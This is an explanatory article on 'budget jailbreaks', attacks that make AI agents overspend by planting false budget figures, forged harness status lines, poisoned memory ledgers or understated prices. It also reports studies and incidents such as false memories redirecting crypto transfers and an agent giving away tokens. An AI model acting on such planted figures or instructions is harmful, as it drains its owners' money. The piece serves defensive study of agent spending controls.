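# Budget jailbreaks: making an AI agent overspend by corrupting its beliefs about its remaining budget and its costs

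## What an agent's budget is and where the limit is kept

A budget jailbreak is an attack that makes an AI agent overspend by giving it false beliefs about its remaining budget or its costs. The agent believes it has more money, tokens or tool calls left than it does, or that its calls use less of the budget than they do, so it keeps working after it should have stopped. "Belief" here means little more than a figure or statement in the text the model works from that is reflected in its next action. The name comes from *Can Adversaries Game Your Economic Firewall?*, a March 2026 blog post by SatGate, a company that sells spending controls for agents.

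### The agent loop and its bill

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, which are programs that search the web, read files, run code or place orders. Ordinary software called the harness runs the tools and assembles the text for each call to the model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. The tool runs, and its result is added to the context, the accumulated text that the model reads at each call. The loop repeats until the model judges the task finished or something else stops it.

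Each round takes time and machine capacity, and usually money. Model providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, with different prices for input and output. Tools can have their own fees. Eilon Cohen, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, says a single user request involves dozens or hundreds of operations. An agent stuck in a loop can exhaust its budget, drain subscription quotas and slow a service for everyone else.

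Input charges grow faster than the conversation does. A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness typically resends the whole context each time, and the provider bills for it again. Suppose the first call sends 2,000 tokens and every round adds 1,000. The twentieth call sends 21,000 tokens, but the twenty calls together send 230,000. With a starting context of *s* tokens and *a* new tokens per round, *n* calls send a total of *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, so over a long run the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Some providers charge less for repeated text that they have cached, but they still bill for it.

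The University of Dayton's *FlyerGPT user budgets and cost saving tips* (2026) bases its advice to users of a campus assistant on the same arithmetic. It recommends keeping the number of turns low so that less history builds up, and trimming a document before uploading it, because the whole file counts against the conversation's budget even if the question concerns only one part.

### How false text reaches the agent

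Wang and colleagues sort an agent's inputs by trustworthiness. They treat the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control their sources, and retrieved documents and training data as somewhere in between. An agent holds all these inputs in one context, separated only by textual markers, which the model processes as a single sequence, whereas a conventional program can keep them in separate channels. The model can therefore mistake text from a web page for text from the developer.

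Prompt injection exploits this with text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction or as reliable fact. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, a file or another resource that the agent reads through a tool. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on such attacks up to October 2025, of which 17 used the direct route and 20 the indirect one. In 30 of the papers, the attack was meant to make the system do something other than its task. Only two papers covered attacks on availability, the category nearest to spending, and both targeted the model's written reasoning. By that count, academic work on injection had barely addressed agents' budgets.

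A false statement such as "Your balance is $500" can mislead an agent about its budget without containing any instruction. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about LLM security, made a similar distinction in August 2026 after a reader objected that an exploit he had described was not classic prompt injection, since the model had never followed instructions from the malicious site. He agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack". A forged price in a tool result is closer to that than to an injected instruction, and a filter that looks for commands may miss it.

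The agent also can't simply ignore what it reads. Wang and colleagues point out that real tasks often require an agent to act on what it finds along the way, and that many defences do well in tests by suppressing that input, then fail on tasks that depend on it. An agent has good reason to look up a current price or an account balance, for example. Attackers can also tamper with text the agent has stored. A post on Princeton University's AI blog discusses Eliza, software behind bots that manage more than $25 million in assets. Eliza's decisions draw on user messages, saved chat history and long-term memory, so someone who alters any of these can change what the bots do with the money.

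### The stopping rule and its four inputs

An agent with a budget has to settle, before each call, whether it can afford the call. The simplest sensible rule takes two lines:

```
remaining = starting budget − recorded spending
go on while remaining ≥ estimated cost of the next call
```

Few agents follow a rule this explicit. A model with a dollar figure in its prompt may check its spending against that figure only loosely, or not at all. But the rule is useful for locating attacks, because an attacker can corrupt only four parts of it: the starting figure, the record of spending, the cost estimate and the decision itself.

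Take an agent with a true budget of $20 that has spent $18 and whose next call will cost $3. Two dollars remain, so it should stop. An attacker could get the call through in any of these ways:

- Raise the starting figure. If the agent takes its budget to be $200, it works out a remainder of $182.
- Shrink the record. If the log shows $8 of spending, $12 appears to remain.
- Lower the estimate. At a supposed price of $0.30, the call fits within the remaining $2.
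- Override the decision. The agent has every number right, but text in its context tells it that the limit no longer applies.

The override is a borderline case of a budget jailbreak. It qualifies if the agent wrongly believes that someone has lifted its limit, since that is a false belief about its budget. If the injected text only tells the agent to ignore the limit, the agent has no such belief, and the attack is ordinary prompt injection with a financial result. The two will often be hard to tell apart in practice.

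All four let the same $3 call through, but they cause different amounts of overspending over a longer run. This is measured by the overspend factor, which is actual spending divided by the true budget. If the starting figure is ten times too high and everything else is accurate, the agent stops near $200, an overspend factor of about ten. If the estimate is false but the record is accurate, the agent stops only $1 over budget, because the call raises the record to $21 and the remainder turns negative. A wrong price does lasting harm only if it also gets into the record, which can happen when the estimate and the record use the same price table. An override has no built-in stopping point, so the run continues until the task ends or some other limit stops it.

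### Three places for a limit

Whether any of these errors costs money depends on where the comparison takes place.

The limit can be stated only in the prompt, in a sentence such as "do not spend more than $10", with no software tracking the spending. The model then has to keep the tally, know the prices and choose to stop. The limit, the tally, the prices and the decision to stop all depend on context that an attacker may be able to write to. This is a self-tracked limit, and it holds only if the agent reads the count correctly and then acts on it. ATXP's *How to Give an AI Agent a Budget* calls such a sentence a soft instruction and reserves "budget" for a ceiling outside the agent's own logic. The distinction is real, though ATXP has a commercial interest in it because it sells a payment product for agents.

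A spending limit set only in the prompt can fail without any attacker. Improvado's *AI agent spend controls* describes a night when the company's own agent ran up $1,768 in charges. The prompt was the only safeguard the company had built. The agent's process could read a working API key (the credential that lets software buy a service) from a local file, and the key's only cap was the account balance.

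In the second arrangement, the harness tracks spending and writes the remaining budget into the context so that the model can pace itself, as Anthropic's task budgets do with tokens. This figure is an advisory budget. The model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, and the harness can keep the record where injected text can't change it. But the model still reads the figure alongside everything else in its context and still decides whether to stop.

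Harnesses have done this kind of counting since the early agents. AutoGPT, an open-source agent program that appeared in 2023, filled each call with past messages, newest first, until it reached a token limit. It then calculated the tokens remaining by subtracting the tokens used from the limit. This measured room in the model's context rather than money, but the subtraction is the same. One copy of the code contains a check that the remainder has not gone below zero, but the check is commented out and never runs.

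The limit can also be kept outside the model as a hard cap, with software that compares spending with the budget and refuses further paid work once the money is gone. In Docker's software for running agents, crossing a budget ends the run, with no prompt offering to continue. Vercel's *AI Gateway Budgets and Spend Limits* describes caps set per team, project, key or team member at a gateway between the customer's programs and the models. A deceived agent under a hard cap may still plan badly and run out of money halfway through its task, but the refusal does not depend on what the agent believes about its balance.

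The gate still takes its starting figure from a setting, and that setting can change. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports findings by the security firm OX Security on the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's default settings let users without administrator rights raise a team's spending limit above $1 million, and the firm demonstrated that a prompt delivered through a malicious link could raise it too. This was not strictly a budget jailbreak, because the limit had actually gone up and an agent that believed the new figure would have been right.

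### Where the term comes from

SatGate's post of 23 March 2026 lists four attacks on "economic firewalls", its term for budget enforcers that sit between agents and paid services. In cost-category manipulation, an injection leads the agent to mistake an expensive operation for a cheap one. In budget envelope spreading, the attacker divides the spending among many agents so that each stays under its own limit. A slow drain consists of small, legitimate-looking requests over days or weeks. In a budget jailbreak, the attacker makes the agent believe it has more budget than it does. SatGate says the attacker can do this by overwriting the agent's internal counter, poisoning its cost estimates, or telling it that its budget is unlimited.

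These attacks fit the stopping rule well because they target the record, the estimate and the starting figure. Cost-category manipulation also belongs here when the agent does its own accounting, since it too works through a false belief about cost. SatGate says the attack amounts to removing the budget if the agent is responsible for tracking its own spending, which follows from the rule. SatGate sells a spending gate, and its post recommends one. The post reports no experiment, so it gives no success rate or measured overspend.

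The term appears to be little used outside SatGate's own writing, although others describe the weakness. PolicyLayer's *What is AI Jailbreaking?*, from another vendor of spending controls, warns that a jailbreak can override a spending rule that exists only in a prompt. The closest category in the standard security lists may be "Memory & Context Poisoning", which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces. That category would cover a falsified spending log in an agent's memory, along with many attacks unrelated to money.

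The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, covers the financial harm in its ranked list of risks, under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. This category covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, and it includes denial of wallet, an attack that aims to run up the victim's bill. Its examples involve floods of requests, oversized inputs and unusually demanding queries, but none involves an agent that is wrong about its own budget.

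Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the category rose from tenth place to sixth in the August 2026 edition. The new text, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, names "crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows" as ways to trigger expensive computation cheaply. This wording is broad enough to cover a budget jailbreak. The security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the entry calls for hard spending caps and for circuit breakers that halt looping agents. The higher rank is weak evidence of actual attacks, because Citadelo says incident data count for only a quarter of the ranking and the community's vote decides most of the order.

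### Amplification is a different attack

Much of unbounded consumption is amplification, which makes a task actually consume more, whatever the agent believes about its budget. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general flaw as asymmetric because the adversary causes heavy consumption without doing equivalent work. For agents, tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* sketches a one-cent request that turns into a $42 bill because a page the agent read contained instructions to be far more thorough than the user had asked. It describes the injection as a nudge into a longer execution path and expressly not as a jailbreak. Each step looks like diligent work, and the answer may well be correct.

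Amplification raises the true cost of the work but leaves the agent able to stop at its limit, whereas a budget jailbreak disables the decision to stop without changing what the work costs. Suppose an agent has $20 for a job that normally costs $2. Tenfold amplification uses up the whole $20, so the victim loses money, but an agent with accurate figures stops there. If the attacker instead only convinces the agent that it has $200, the agent still finishes the job for $2 and the victim loses nothing.

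Amplification and a false budget can together cause an overspend that neither would cause alone. If amplification raises the cost of a job to $100 and the agent believes it has $200, it spends the full $100, five times its true budget of $20. A budget jailbreak therefore needs a task that can use more than the true budget, either because the task is open-ended or was too large for its budget to begin with, or because the attacker has inflated it. For the same reason, a test on a short, cheap task will show no overspend even if the agent fully believes the false figure.

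## How the agent's count of what remains can be corrupted

The stopping rule subtracts recorded spending from a starting budget, so an attacker can make the remainder look larger to the agent by raising the budget figure or lowering the spending figure. The attacker doesn't need to break into the agent if either number is in text that outsiders can write. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, assumes an attacker who never compromises the agent or its host but can alter tool outputs, external documents, database records, error messages and intermediate results. The paper covers amplification attacks, but an attacker can use the same channels to supply a false budget or spending figure.

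These channels don't let an attacker change the provider's usage data, the token counts returned with each model response. Software can add those up regardless of what the agent believes, so they are the obvious check on a corrupted count. What this check reveals depends on which number the attacker changed.

### A count shown to the model

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, in beta during 2026, that lets a developer give the model Claude a token budget for a whole agentic loop. A loop is everything the model does in response to one user message, and it can take many requests. As the model works, Anthropic's server inserts a marker into the context showing how many tokens are left, and the model uses this count to pace itself and finish in an orderly way. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. The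 enforced limit is a separate setting that cuts off the output of a single request.

Anthropic works through an example in which the model audits a code repository with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | Tokens counted against the budget | Countdown afterwards | Input tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 (reasoning and a tool call) | about 95,000 | about 20 |
| 2 | 6,800 (2,800 of tool result, 4,000 of reasoning and a second tool call) | about 88,200 | about 7,800 |
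| 3 | 7,200 (1,200 of tool result, 6,000 of final report) | about 81,000 | about 13,000 |

The harness resends the whole history each time, but the countdown counts each piece only once, so it falls by 19,000. The bill covers the 15,000 tokens that the model generated and the roughly 20,800 that the harness sent, about 35,800 in total, some of them at a discount for cached text. The countdown therefore includes little more than half of the billed tokens in this short run, and the share shrinks as the resent history grows. A developer who uses the countdown to measure spending will be wrong even without an attack.

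According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*, only the model can see the countdown, and the provider's responses contain no field for the remaining budget. To track it, a developer has to add up the output tokens of every request and the tokens of the tool results sent back in between. Here that gives 15,000 plus 4,000, which matches the 19,000 on the server's side. The harness can therefore calculate what the marker should have shown, but it can't see which figure the model is acting on. If the model is using a different number, the first sign will be its behaviour or a remark in its written reasoning.

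### False announcements of a larger budget

In the simplest attack, the attacker tells the agent that its limit has changed, without altering the record of spending. The attacker writes in a web page, document or email that the owner has raised the budget from $20 to $200, or has removed it. Anyone who can get text into the agent's context can try this.

Such a claim can seem plausible because real budgets do change during a run. Anthropic lets developers set a new task budget partway through, for instance when the user asks for more work. They do this through a setting in the request to the server. An agent whose budget is stated only in its prompt has no such separate channel, so a genuine top-up may reach it as just another sentence.

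A false budget announcement that includes a figure still gives the agent a point at which to stop. An agent that believes its budget is unlimited has no limit to compare its spending with, so even an accurate record of that spending does not keep it from overspending.

Usage data are a poor way to detect this error. The agent's tally of its spending can match the provider's to the last token, because nobody has altered the usage record. The error is in the starting figure, so a monitor can find it only by comparing that figure with the budget in the developer's own configuration.

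The closest measurements are of attacks that use forged orders. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried to alter cryptocurrency trades by planting messages in tool results. The messages addressed the model by name, were presented as important and carried the user's signature. With a default system prompt, agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o each did what the attacker wanted in 75% of 390 attempts, but an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in fewer than 1%. Newer models may well be even harder to fool with a blatant message. But a false budget notice is a different test, because it need not contain an order that the model could refuse.

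### Imitated status messages

A harness that tracks the budget usually reports what remains to the model in short lines with a fixed format. An attacker who controls a tool's output can return a line in the same format that shows a larger remaining budget. The attacker has to know the format, but anyone can look it up if the harness is open source. After reading the false line, the agent believes it has spent less than it has, because it has no reason to think its limit has changed.

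How long the agent's count stays wrong depends on how often the harness reports the remaining budget. If the harness writes a correct line after every call, a newer line contradicts the forged one almost immediately, and the attacker has to keep repeating the forgery. If it reports only at certain thresholds, the agent may rely on one forged line for many calls.

Real harnesses steer models with this kind of plain text. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate published research. Agents tend to stop early on this test, so whenever the model replied without calling a tool, the harness appended a message instructing it to take the next step and saying it had plenty of time left. The message was genuine, but a model would not be able to distinguish it by wording alone from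 a similar sentence in a downloaded file.

Role tags, the textual markers that separate the sources in a context, are supposed to show the model where each piece of text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models rely more on style than on tags to identify the source. The experiment placed text written in the model's own style inside tool tags, then used the model's internal representations to measure how strongly the text registered as the model's own. A model that followed the tags would score zero, but the scores stayed between 85% and 98%. This makes it plausible that a model would mistake a well-imitated status line for one from the harness, but the experiment used the styles of users and models, so applying the result to budget messages is an inference.

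Anthropic's marker has an advantage over a line that a harness adds, because the server writes it and an outsider who controls a web page can't edit it. The outsider could only place an imitation elsewhere in the context. Anthropic's documentation doesn't include any test of whether Claude would follow an imitation.

A forged remainder is fairly easy to find afterwards. Suppose a tool result in Anthropic's example gives the remainder as 97,000 tokens after the second request. This looks possible because it is below the starting budget, but the usage data show that the correct figure is 88,200. The forged figure is 8,800 tokens too high. It can't be too high by more than the agent has already spent unless it exceeds the original budget. A cautious forger therefore gains little from any one false figure and has to keep adding more, and each one stays in the log next to usage data that contradict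 it.

### A ledger in the agent's memory

An agent that works for days can't rely on its context alone, so it may keep its spending record in a notes file or a memory database and read it back later. An attacker who can write to that store can edit the record directly, and one who can't can try sending the agent a message that leads it to save a false entry. If either attack works, the agent starts its next session from the wrong balance.

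Patlan and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, showed that outsiders can rewrite stored state in this way. They studied ElizaOS, the framework behind the Eliza bots, which keeps its conversation history in one database shared across users, sessions and platforms. The attacker posted a Discord message that contained invented history in ElizaOS's own format and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the bot retrieved the invented history and sent the funds to the attacker's address. The researchers ran this on a test network. They also planted a false instruction directly in an agent's database, and it redirected a transfer even though the conversation at the time contained no injected text.

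They then measured the effect on a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, with four models and three system prompts. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, false memories succeeded in 55.1% of attempts across the three prompts, while the forged messages in tool results never exceeded 6%. Warnings helped only partly. In the trading tasks, false memories succeeded against that model 74% of the time with the default prompt and 57% with a prompt that warned about risky content in memory. A prompt that told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction lowered the rate to 36%, but under that prompt GPT-4o completed only 11 of 78 ordinary trading tasks, compared with 68 without it. Extra training worked far better, cutting the success rate against a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only on single-step tasks.

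The benchmark placed the false memory directly into the model's context, so 55% is how often a model acts on a false memory it has already retrieved, not how often attackers manage to plant one. The study tested transfers, trades and votes rather than budget counters, but some of its injections are similar in form. One example is a note in the voting tasks that an action was already approved and needed no confirmation, which resembles a claim that somebody has lifted a limit.

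Asking the owner for confirmation has much the same weakness when it is used to protect a budget. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d’Oleire Uquillas notes of the same study that a bot could ask for permission and still fill in the attacker's address as the default. An agent with a corrupted ledger would do something similar if it asked its owner to approve a $3 call with "$12 remaining", because the owner would be relying on the false balance to decide.

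Later research points in both directions on how hard planting is:

- *InjecMEM* (2026) needs just one interaction and no access to the memory store, and the planted memory keeps working as harmless ones accumulate.
- *SMSR* (2026) cites a success rate of about 98% at planting memories for MINJA, an earlier attack that uses nothing but queries to the agent.
- *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the tests behind MINJA's results were largely idealised.
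- *MemPoison* (2026) gives a reason to expect lower rates in practice. Many memory systems extract and rewrite what they save, and earlier attacks assumed that the injected text would go in unchanged. The paper's own aim is an attack that survives the rewriting.

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), eagerly saving and retrieving memories helps an agent with long tasks but also gives an attacker more opportunities to attack.

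*SMSR* reports that a large store of legitimate memories dilutes an attack, although in one earlier experiment 10 poisoned entries among 110 still made up 48% of what the agent retrieved. Dilution probably protects a spending ledger less, because a single false entry can mislead an agent that looks up only its latest balance.

Software can recompute a ledger, which it can't do for most memories. If the agent stores only a running balance, an auditor can learn from the provider's usage data only that the balance is $10 off. If the agent stores an entry for each call, the auditor can compare the entries with the provider's records and find the first one that doesn't match a call, such as an invented refund.

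### Counts lost in a summary

Even without an attacker, the count can go wrong when the harness discards part of the context. Most harnesses do this through compaction. When the context nears the model's limit, they ask the model to summarise the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary.

Salle and colleagues measured what summaries omit when an agent's context is compacted. In one of their benchmarks, three rules against cheating appeared only in the opening message. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because each later summary drew on an earlier one that had already lost some. The summaries omitted rules even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

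Summaries of real coding sessions lost less overall. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 sessions and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them. It dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the statements about what to leave alone. They also cite an earlier test, COMPINT, in which constraints such as a ban on deleting emails without confirmation survived only about 17% of the time. That test mostly used open-weight models and simulated compaction. None of this involved money, but a spending limit seems to belong with the instructions that are dropped more often, since it restricts how the agent works and the agent can't recover it by rereading the files it has produced.

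When an agent's context fills up and is replaced by a summary, the summary may leave out the spending limit, and the agent may then carry on as though it had none. If the summary keeps the limit but leaves out the record of spending, the agent may assume that its whole budget is left. The summary might also keep an old balance, such as "$12 left", which the agent treats as current long after it has spent part of the $12. An outsider can't choose what the summary omits, but can make the agent summarize sooner by filling its context with oversized tool results of the kind that *Bounded Autonomy* describes.

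Anthropic's countdown continues correctly after compaction when Anthropic's server does the summarising. When the developer's software does it, the server has no record of how many tokens the discarded text used, so the developer has to supply a value named "remaining". In Anthropic's example, the run has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, so the value should be 83,000. If the developer leaves it out, the countdown starts again from 128,000.

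Repeated resets do more damage than a single one. Suppose the harness compacts after every 45,000 tokens and never supplies the value. Ignoring the tokens in the summaries, the marker never falls below 83,000. After ten rounds the run has used 450,000 tokens, three and a half times its 128,000-token budget, and the model has seen no sign of running low. Supplying the value only once doesn't help either, because the server falls back to the full total whenever it is missing. Anthropic therefore tells developers to send it on every later request. The problem is easy to see in the usage data, where the running sum passes 128,000 in the third round and keeps climbing while the remainder shown to the model jumps back up at each compaction.

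The opposite mistake, lowering "remaining" on each request while still resending the full history, makes the countdown fall too fast. The server already subtracts the tokens in that history, so those tokens are subtracted twice. In the audit example, the developer would send 95,000 with the second request, and the server would subtract the first 5,000 again along with the new 6,800, leaving 83,200 instead of 88,200. If the developer then sent 88,200 with the third request, the countdown would end at 69,200 instead of 81,000. The June version of the documentation warns developers that Claude will then wrap up earlier than its budget requires.

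A countdown that runs too fast doesn't make an agent overspend, though an attacker could use it to make the agent give up early. To inflate the count, the attacker would have to change the value that the developer's software sends. Someone who can only write web pages can't do that unless the software keeps its running total somewhere the agent's tools can edit.

The count can also restart without compaction. A new user message that carries no tool results starts a new loop with a fresh budget. Anthropic's example of such a message is "Continue." A harness that sends this automatically whenever the agent stops therefore gives it a new budget each time. Currently, the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the context, which reduces the effect of the reset. But the budget does not cap the whole job, even if the owner meant it to.

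### Restarts and the Lobstar Wilde accident

A crash can remove more information than a summary does. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a large amount of cryptocurrency to a stranger on X who had asked for a small sum. ForkLog, a news site, reports that the agent's builder had given it a wallet with $50,000 on 20 February. Strangers had then created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply.

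The builder, who writes as pashpashpash, explains the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool call with an overlong name had made the agent's session impossible to load. The harness normally prompts the agent to save important facts before compaction, but this session crashed without compacting, so this never happened. The agent's identity and notes survived on disk, but its knowledge that it already held about 52 million tokens existed only in the lost conversation.

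In the new session, the agent read its old transcripts and resumed its habit of buying tokens and sending them to people who begged for money. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, and sent them all, believing it had just bought all of them.

The builder at first suspected prompt injection but concluded there had been none. His account is a reconstruction by the person responsible, and other reports differ on details. He puts the loss at about $450,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000 and attributes it to a software bug that sent a thousand times the intended amount. The thousandfold error fits both explanations, because a forgotten holding of that size would also make the transfer about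 a thousand times too large.

The agent saw the correct balance throughout, but it was wrong about how much of the money was new and had no earlier balance to subtract. A budgeted agent has the same problem if it restarts with access to its account but without its spending record. It can see how much the account holds, but not how much of that money it may still spend. Provider usage data would not have caught this error, because the money left through a wallet. The relevant record was the wallet's transaction history, which listed the purchase and the earlier gift separately.

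### Handover to sub-agents

Many agents pass parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context. The main agent decides what to tell them about the budget, and the harness decides whether their spending flows back into the main count. If an agent with $20 starts three sub-agents and passes each of them the original figure, the four together can spend $80 while every one of them keeps an accurate record. (Several agents drawing on one shared balance at the same moment is a separate fault, which belongs to enforcement.)

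A countdown like Anthropic's tracks one conversation, so it would miss nearly all the tokens a sub-agent uses in a separate conversation. If the sub-agent uses 60,000 tokens and returns a summary of 1,000, the main agent's countdown falls by little more than 1,000. A sub-agent that has read a poisoned page can also report a false cost in its return message, and the main agent will treat that report as it treats other tool results.

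These faults occur in ordinary software. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 entries on budget failures from the public issue trackers of agent frameworks, including 63 confirmed incidents of overspending. Khan assigned 22 entries to faulty visibility of costs and 11 to delegation among agents. A second rater agreed well with him on the cost-visibility group but only moderately on the grouping as a whole. The collection can't be used to estimate how common the failures are, because Khan selected projects partly for having them. But counts do go wrong without an attacker, so a discrepancy alone is weak evidence of an attack.

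Usage data help track sub-agents' spending only if the harness labels every call with the job it belongs to. Subtracting the main agent's own count from the job's total then gives what the sub-agents spent. Without labels, the provider's records show only a total for the account, which can't be divided by job. Khan also points out that a response cancelled midway may arrive without its final usage figure, and that any count the customer keeps relies on the provider to report usage truthfully. He leaves it to operators to reconcile the reported usage with the bill.

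## How cost estimates can be corrupted

A cost estimate that is too low does little harm if the record of spending is accurate, because the agent stops after one call too many, as in the earlier example of the $3 call. It does more harm when that one call is very expensive, or when the wrong price also goes into the record.

Agents also estimate the cost of whole jobs, and an accurate record helps less with these estimates. An agent with a $20 budget that expects a $60 job to cost $15 will start the job and reach its limit with perhaps a third of the work done. Its owner then has to write off the $20 or approve more money.

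A cost estimate may be the model's own forecast, a quote from a tool or seller, a guess based on what the call appears to do, or a figure from a price table in the harness.

### The model's own forecast

Models tend to underestimate their costs even when nobody is misleading them. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting agents work through tasks with no budget limit while logging the cost of every turn. They then replayed each log to the same model up to a given turn, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked how much more the task would take. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. They could then check each range against what the agent spent in the rest of the original run.

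The study tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The four environments were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Search-R1 (questions that take several searches to answer), SWE-bench (real software issues from GitHub) and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. Each model produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates in each environment.

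In all twenty model-task pairings, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it at every stage of a run. Models that were weaker at a task gave more optimistic estimates for it. Even in successful runs, the predicted range contained the true cost only 50.2% of the time in the best pairing (Gemini in the warehouse) and never in the worst (Qwen on Search-R1). In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of the budget.

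Training helped unevenly. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban estimates, first with worked examples and then with rewards. The examples alone raised its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones from 25.5% to about 90%. Its interval coverage, the share of cases in which the true cost fell inside the estimated range, rose from 10.5% to only 47% after both stages. The 47% figure applies to one small model on one puzzle, although the paper's abstract presents it as a ceiling. The same kind of training reached 56.7% coverage on Search-R1 and 78.5% in the warehouse, but 0% on SWE-bench. Coverage also depends on the width of the range. Training on ranges 1,000 tokens wide pushed coverage above 90%, but the middle of the range was then off by 170%, so the estimates were not much use for budgeting.

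Forecasts made before any work has begun have the same bias. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models inspect a code repository and estimate how many tokens they would need to fix an issue, without fixing it. When compared with real runs on the same 500 issues, the forecasts had a correlation with actual use of at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. All eight models underestimated their token use, especially for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on forecasting, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice the task's cost.

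Some of the error in these estimates is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task could use up to thirty times as many tokens as another, although the largest of an agent's four runs on a problem typically used about twice as many as the smallest. This random variation can explain why estimates correlate weakly with actual use, but not why they are mostly too low. Re-sending the conversation history on each turn can't fully explain the low estimates either, because *BAGEN* counts only the new tokens in each turn and finds the same optimism.

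Later models still give ranges that are too narrow. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,712 runs from agents built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the tasks repeated most often, the 90% ranges that agents gave at the start contained the true total only 52.7% of the time. This shows that the agents were overconfident, but not whether they tended to guess too low or too high.

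Agents already tend to underestimate their costs, so an attacker who wants a low estimate may need only to stop the agent from correcting it, for example with a tool result suggesting that the job is nearly done. A low forecast is also poor evidence of tampering, since forecasts are usually low without it. But the measurements of this tendency come from runs without an attacker, so they don't show how much planted text would lower a forecast.

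In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues calculated that a harness that ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An attacker who kept the model optimistic would cancel most of that saving in tokens.

Software can make some forecasts without asking the model. In the warehouse, extrapolating from the average cost per turn often predicted total spending about as well as the models did, although the models predicted storage use better. *TokenCast* makes no LLM calls and instead uses a statistical model trained on logs of earlier runs. Its forecasts before a task began were on average 2.2% worse than those of the strongest alternative in each comparison, but once calls had finished and it could use their actual costs, its forecasts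 were 27.8% better. A sentence on a web page about how cheap the rest of the job will be should influence such a forecast less than an LLM's. An attacker could still distort it by making the run itself unusual.

### Prices stated by tools and sellers

An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions. If a description includes a price, the agent's cost estimate comes from whoever wrote the description. A tool's results can also include a price quote. A seller may understate the price so that the agent will call its tool, and a third party may plant a false price in a page the agent consults.

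An accurate price quote can still mislead an agent. For example, a quote of "$0.02 per record" doesn't include the number of records the request will return. If the agent takes $0.02 as the price of the whole request and 1,000 records come back, the request will cost $20, a thousand times the agent's estimate.

How much an agent overspends because of a false quote depends on whether the harness records actual charges or quoted prices. Suppose an agent has $5 and plans 50 lookups at a quoted $0.02 each, but the seller charges $0.20, so the job costs $10 instead of the expected $1. If the harness records actual charges, the agent runs out of money after 25 lookups, with half the job done but no overspend. If the harness records quoted prices, the agent finishes all 50 lookups and believes it has $4 left, when it has spent twice its budget. On an open-ended job, it would continue for 250 lookups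 and spend $50.

Some software records the price that the seller reports. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards calls to model providers and other services and tracks their cost. An operator can set a flat cost per request for a service, but LiteLLM's *Pass-Through Cost & Usage Tracking* states that a price reported by the service always takes precedence. The flat cost defaults to zero, so letting it take precedence would erase real charges. If LiteLLM can't parse the reported price, it records the request's cost as zero instead of using the operator's flat cost.

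This works well if the service is honest, but a dishonest service could report a low or unreadable price, leaving the caller's budget almost untouched, and send a larger invoice later. The documentation doesn't describe this abuse, and operators presumably connect mostly to services they trust. They would also find the difference when they compared the invoice with LiteLLM's record, but only after the agent had spent the money.

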